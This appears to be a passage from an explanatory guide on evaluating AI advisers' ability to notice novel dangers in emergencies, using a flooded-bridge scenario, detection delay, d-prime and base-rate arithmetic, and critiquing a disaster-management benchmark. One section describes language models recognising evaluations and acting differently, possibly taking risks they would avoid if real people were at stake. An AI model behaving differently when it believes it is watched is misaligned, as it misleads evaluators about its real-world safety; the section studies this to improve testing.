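In a real emergency, the messages would arrive one at a time. Suppose the officer asks for a plan at minute 0, the inspector reports the damaged pier at minute 6 and the first bus reaches the bridge at minute 10. A model that warns the officer at minute 8 has a detection delay of two minutes, which leaves two more to contact the driver. An ordinary scoring system would also count a warning at minute 11 as a correct detection, although the bus is already on the bridge. Evaluators should count only warnings that leave enough time for a person to read the answer and act.

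Testers should measure how long a model takes to detect novelty from the moment the evidence reaches it. A pier may have lost its support an hour earlier, but no adviser could have known that from the messages received so far. If the inspector's report took 50 minutes to arrive, the county needs better communications, because a better model would not have shortened that delay.

A simulation can also make gathering information use up time or other resources. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test that does this while hazards spread and conditions change. In the flood, each question to the inspector could take a minute, so a model that asks for every possible detail would run out of time.

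Detecting novelty faster usually means more false alarms. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* plots the false-alarm rate against the average delay as the alarm's sensitivity changes. A county comparing two advisers should look at their delays at the same false-alarm rate, because otherwise the faster one may just be set to a more sensitive threshold. It should also count false alarms per emergency rather than per message, because even a low rate per message adds up over many messages.

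### Scoring what the model does next

Grok-4.20's results show why evaluators need to check more than whether a model's answer mentions the novelty. In the flood, the officer needs to know what to do with the buses. The table shows how evaluators might judge several answers.

| Model's answer | Damaged pier | Pink railings |
|---|---|---|
| Send the buses over the bridge | Dangerous | Correct |
| Mention the inspector's message, then send the buses over the bridge | Dangerous | Correct |
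| Ask about the bridge but let the buses continue | Dangerous unless the reply comes in time | Nearly harmless |
| Hold the buses before the bridge and call the inspector | Safe, with a short delay | Short, needless delay |
| Send the buses by the hill road | Correct | Needless 40-minute delay |
| Hand the decision to the county engineer | Safe only if she can answer before minute 10 | Wastes her time |

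Holding the buses is reversible and gives the officer time to find out more, but it would be unsafe if the place where they were waiting were about to flood. Experts should therefore set the scores for each scenario before any model takes the test, based on the likely harm from each action. A general rule rewarding every request for help or every cautious answer would encourage developers to build advisers that never commit to a course of action.

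Evaluators should still record the model's stated reason, which can help to show whether it overlooked the damaged pier or explained it away.

### Deciding what counts as novel

Developers of large models rarely publish their training data, so evaluators usually can't know whether it includes accounts of a similar flood. It almost certainly includes accounts of floods that weakened bridges, so the situation is probably not new to the model. It is new relative to the county's plan, which assumes a sound bridge.

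The simplest solution is to define novelty relative to a written procedure. Evaluators name the assumption behind the usual action, then separately ask several experienced people what to do in each version of a scenario. They keep the scenario only if the experts agree that the decisive fact changes the right action and the odd fact does not. The panel should include people who know the area, because a fact that surprises outside specialists may be routine to them. This tests how well a model notices exceptions to the procedure, which is what the county needs to know, but not how it would handle something absent from its training.

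To test that harder claim, evaluators can turn off web search and use events that happened after the model's training data ended. They can also invent a device or chemical and describe its properties in the prompt. However, a new event may closely resemble an old one, and a model may guess that an invented chemical is part of a test. Evaluators should also keep the scenarios private, since a published test can end up in the next model's training data.

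Singh and colleagues checked whether a change mattered to each model by measuring how often the model encountered the changed part of the task. Every model did so in at least 91% of attempts. This check is useful because if a model would have chosen the hill road anyway, the damaged pier does not test whether it can notice the danger.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. The bridge scenario is tidy and contains a convenient message from an inspector, so a model might guess that the message was put there for a reason. It would then look harder for a hidden problem than it would among hundreds of untidy messages in a real flood, and the test would overstate its hit rate. It might also take a risk it would avoid if it believed people were really on the bus.

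*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading language models can often detect when they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports evidence of this in models' internal activity. For each of six models, a simple classifier trained on that activity could distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use, with an AUROC above 0.7.

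A model may recognise a test without acting differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 models and finds that the ability to detect a test, the resulting behaviour and the ease of controlling that behaviour can diverge substantially. Evaluators therefore have to measure directly whether recognising a test changes what the model does.

Testers could present the same flood both as an obvious exam question and as a long incident log with spelling mistakes, repeated messages and irrelevant calls. If a model identifies 85% of the decisive facts in the exam and 60% in the log, the 60% is the better guide to how it would perform in real use. However, the log is also harder to read, so part of the difference might come from that rather than from the model recognising a test. Adding the same clutter to the exam version would help to separate the two effects.

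Li and colleagues' software also measures how easily models identify a benchmark as a test. Evaluators could use it to find and rewrite scenarios that stand out from real incident logs. They could also run the adviser during real emergencies without showing responders its advice, as researchers did with the newer Epic sepsis model, and review that advice afterward. This removes most signs that the model is being tested, but truly novel cases are so rare that collecting enough could take years.

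### When a flag is worth acting on

Suppose an adviser flags 60% of novel emergencies as novel, and 10% of familiar ones. D-prime is a common measure of how well it separates the two. The measure assumes that the adviser gives each case a strangeness score and that the scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for familiar cases and one for novel ones. D-prime is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations.

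A false-alarm rate of 10% means that the threshold for a flag lies 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the familiar cases. A hit rate of 60% means that it lies 0.25 below the centre of the novel ones. The distance between the centres is therefore

1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53.

An adviser that could not tell the two apart would have a d-prime of 0, so 1.53 is a real ability. But it doesn't show how often a flag is right, which also depends on how common novel emergencies are. Suppose they make up one in 50. Out of 5,000 emergencies:

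- 100 are novel, and the adviser flags 60 of them
- 4,900 are familiar, and the adviser flags 490 of them.

Only 60 of the 550 flags (about 11%) are correct. A test with equal numbers of novel and familiar cases would hide this, because 60 of every 70 flags (86%) would be correct. Evaluators can use such a test to measure hits and false alarms, but they have to recalculate the share of correct flags for the mix of cases the service handles.

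Now suppose the crew stops to investigate at every flag. The rule for evacuations applies here too, with C as the cost of each stop and L as the loss avoided by stopping in a novel case. Stopping is worthwhile if

60 × L > 550 × C, or L > 9.2 × C.

The avoided loss therefore has to be about nine times the harm the delay causes. If stopping prevents the loss only half the time, the loss has to be about 18 times that harm.

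The table shows how this changes with a better adviser, a different threshold or a different mix of emergencies.

| Situation | Hits | False alarms | D-prime | Correct flags | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original adviser, 1 in 50 novel | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 11% | 9.2 × C |
| Better at spotting novel cases | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 16% | 6.4 × C |
| Better at ruling out familiar cases | 60% | 2% | 2.3 | 38% | 2.6 × C |
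| Original adviser with a stricter threshold | 30% | 2% | 1.5 | 23% | 4.3 × C |
| Original adviser, 1 in 10 novel | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 40% | 2.5 × C |

When novel cases are rare, reducing false alarms improves the reliability of a flag more than increasing hits does, even though the adviser with a 90% hit rate has the higher d-prime. A stricter threshold also makes flags more reliable, even if the adviser is no better at telling novel cases from familiar ones, but the adviser then misses 70 of the 100 novel emergencies instead of 40. If each missed case could kill dozens of people and a stop takes only a few minutes, the original threshold is the better choice despite its many false alarms.

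A less disruptive response to flags can help as much as a better adviser. Suppose L is 100 units and a full stop causes a loss of 15. Stopping at all 550 flags prevents losses of 6,000 but causes losses of 8,250, so the county would do better to ignore the flags. Suppose instead that the officer first makes a phone call, which causes a loss of 1 unit. The call confirms 50 of the 60 novel cases and mistakenly confirms 10 of the familiar ones, and the crew stops only for those 60. The calls cause losses of 550 and the stops 900, but together they prevent losses of 5,000, for a net gain of 3,550. Calling first also reduces the risk of alert fatigue, because most false alarms take one person a minute and never reach the crew.

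These results depend on rates that a small test can't measure well. If an adviser flags 12 of 20 novel scenarios, its measured hit rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. With 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. The share of novel cases is even harder to estimate, so a service should check whether its decision would change if one case in 200 were novel rather than one in 20.

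### A disaster benchmark without surprises

Current disaster benchmarks test skills other than detecting novelty. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) tests an AI agent on five decisions in sequence. The agent judges whether a social media post is informative, what kind of humanitarian need it shows and how severe the damage is, then judges damage from a satellite image and from a drone image. At each step, a separate model supplies confidence scores for the possible labels, and the agent either picks a label or asks for more data.

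The agent was right in 88% of its decisions. A simple rule of always choosing the label with the highest confidence score got 82% right, and 61 people with experience of disasters got 63% right. The people did not see the confidence scores, so we can't tell from the study how well they would have done with the same help. Only 12 of the 61 were professional stakeholders in rescue or relief work, while 30 were volunteers and 19 were disaster victims.

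A correct label earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 5 and ends the run, and asking for more data costs 1. If the chance of being right is p, choosing a label is worth

p − 5 × (1 − p) = 6p − 5.

If we ignore the later steps, asking is worthwhile only if it raises p by more than 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. During evaluation the agent never asked, while the people asked about 10% of the time. Asking also replaces the post or image with another one chosen at random, whereas a call to the bridge inspector would provide more information about the same case.

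Dcruz and colleagues report that 1,736 of 1,809 runs achieved the perfect score of 5 but that the average score was 1.4. These results can't both be right, because the average would have been 4.6 even if all the other runs had received the minimum of −5. An accuracy of 88% at each step would give an average of about 1.1, so the reported average is more plausible than the number of perfect runs.

The benchmark does not test for novelty. The social media posts come from seven disasters in 2017, and the researchers divided them into training and validation sets by type of label, not by disaster. The same hurricane could therefore appear in both sets. The researchers also merged rare categories, such as missing people, into broader ones. The five items in a run are unrelated, so no situation develops over time, and the study does not measure how quickly anyone has to decide. The answers are labels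 rather than actions, and an agent can correctly label a building as destroyed but still give bad advice about whether to send a rescue team into it.

Some of this would be easy to change. The researchers could leave one disaster out of training and use it only for the final test, which would show how much accuracy falls in an unfamiliar event. They could also take all five items from the same place and present them in the order they became available. To test whether the agent notices a decisive exception, they would have to add facts such as the damaged pier and ask the agent where to send the rescue team.
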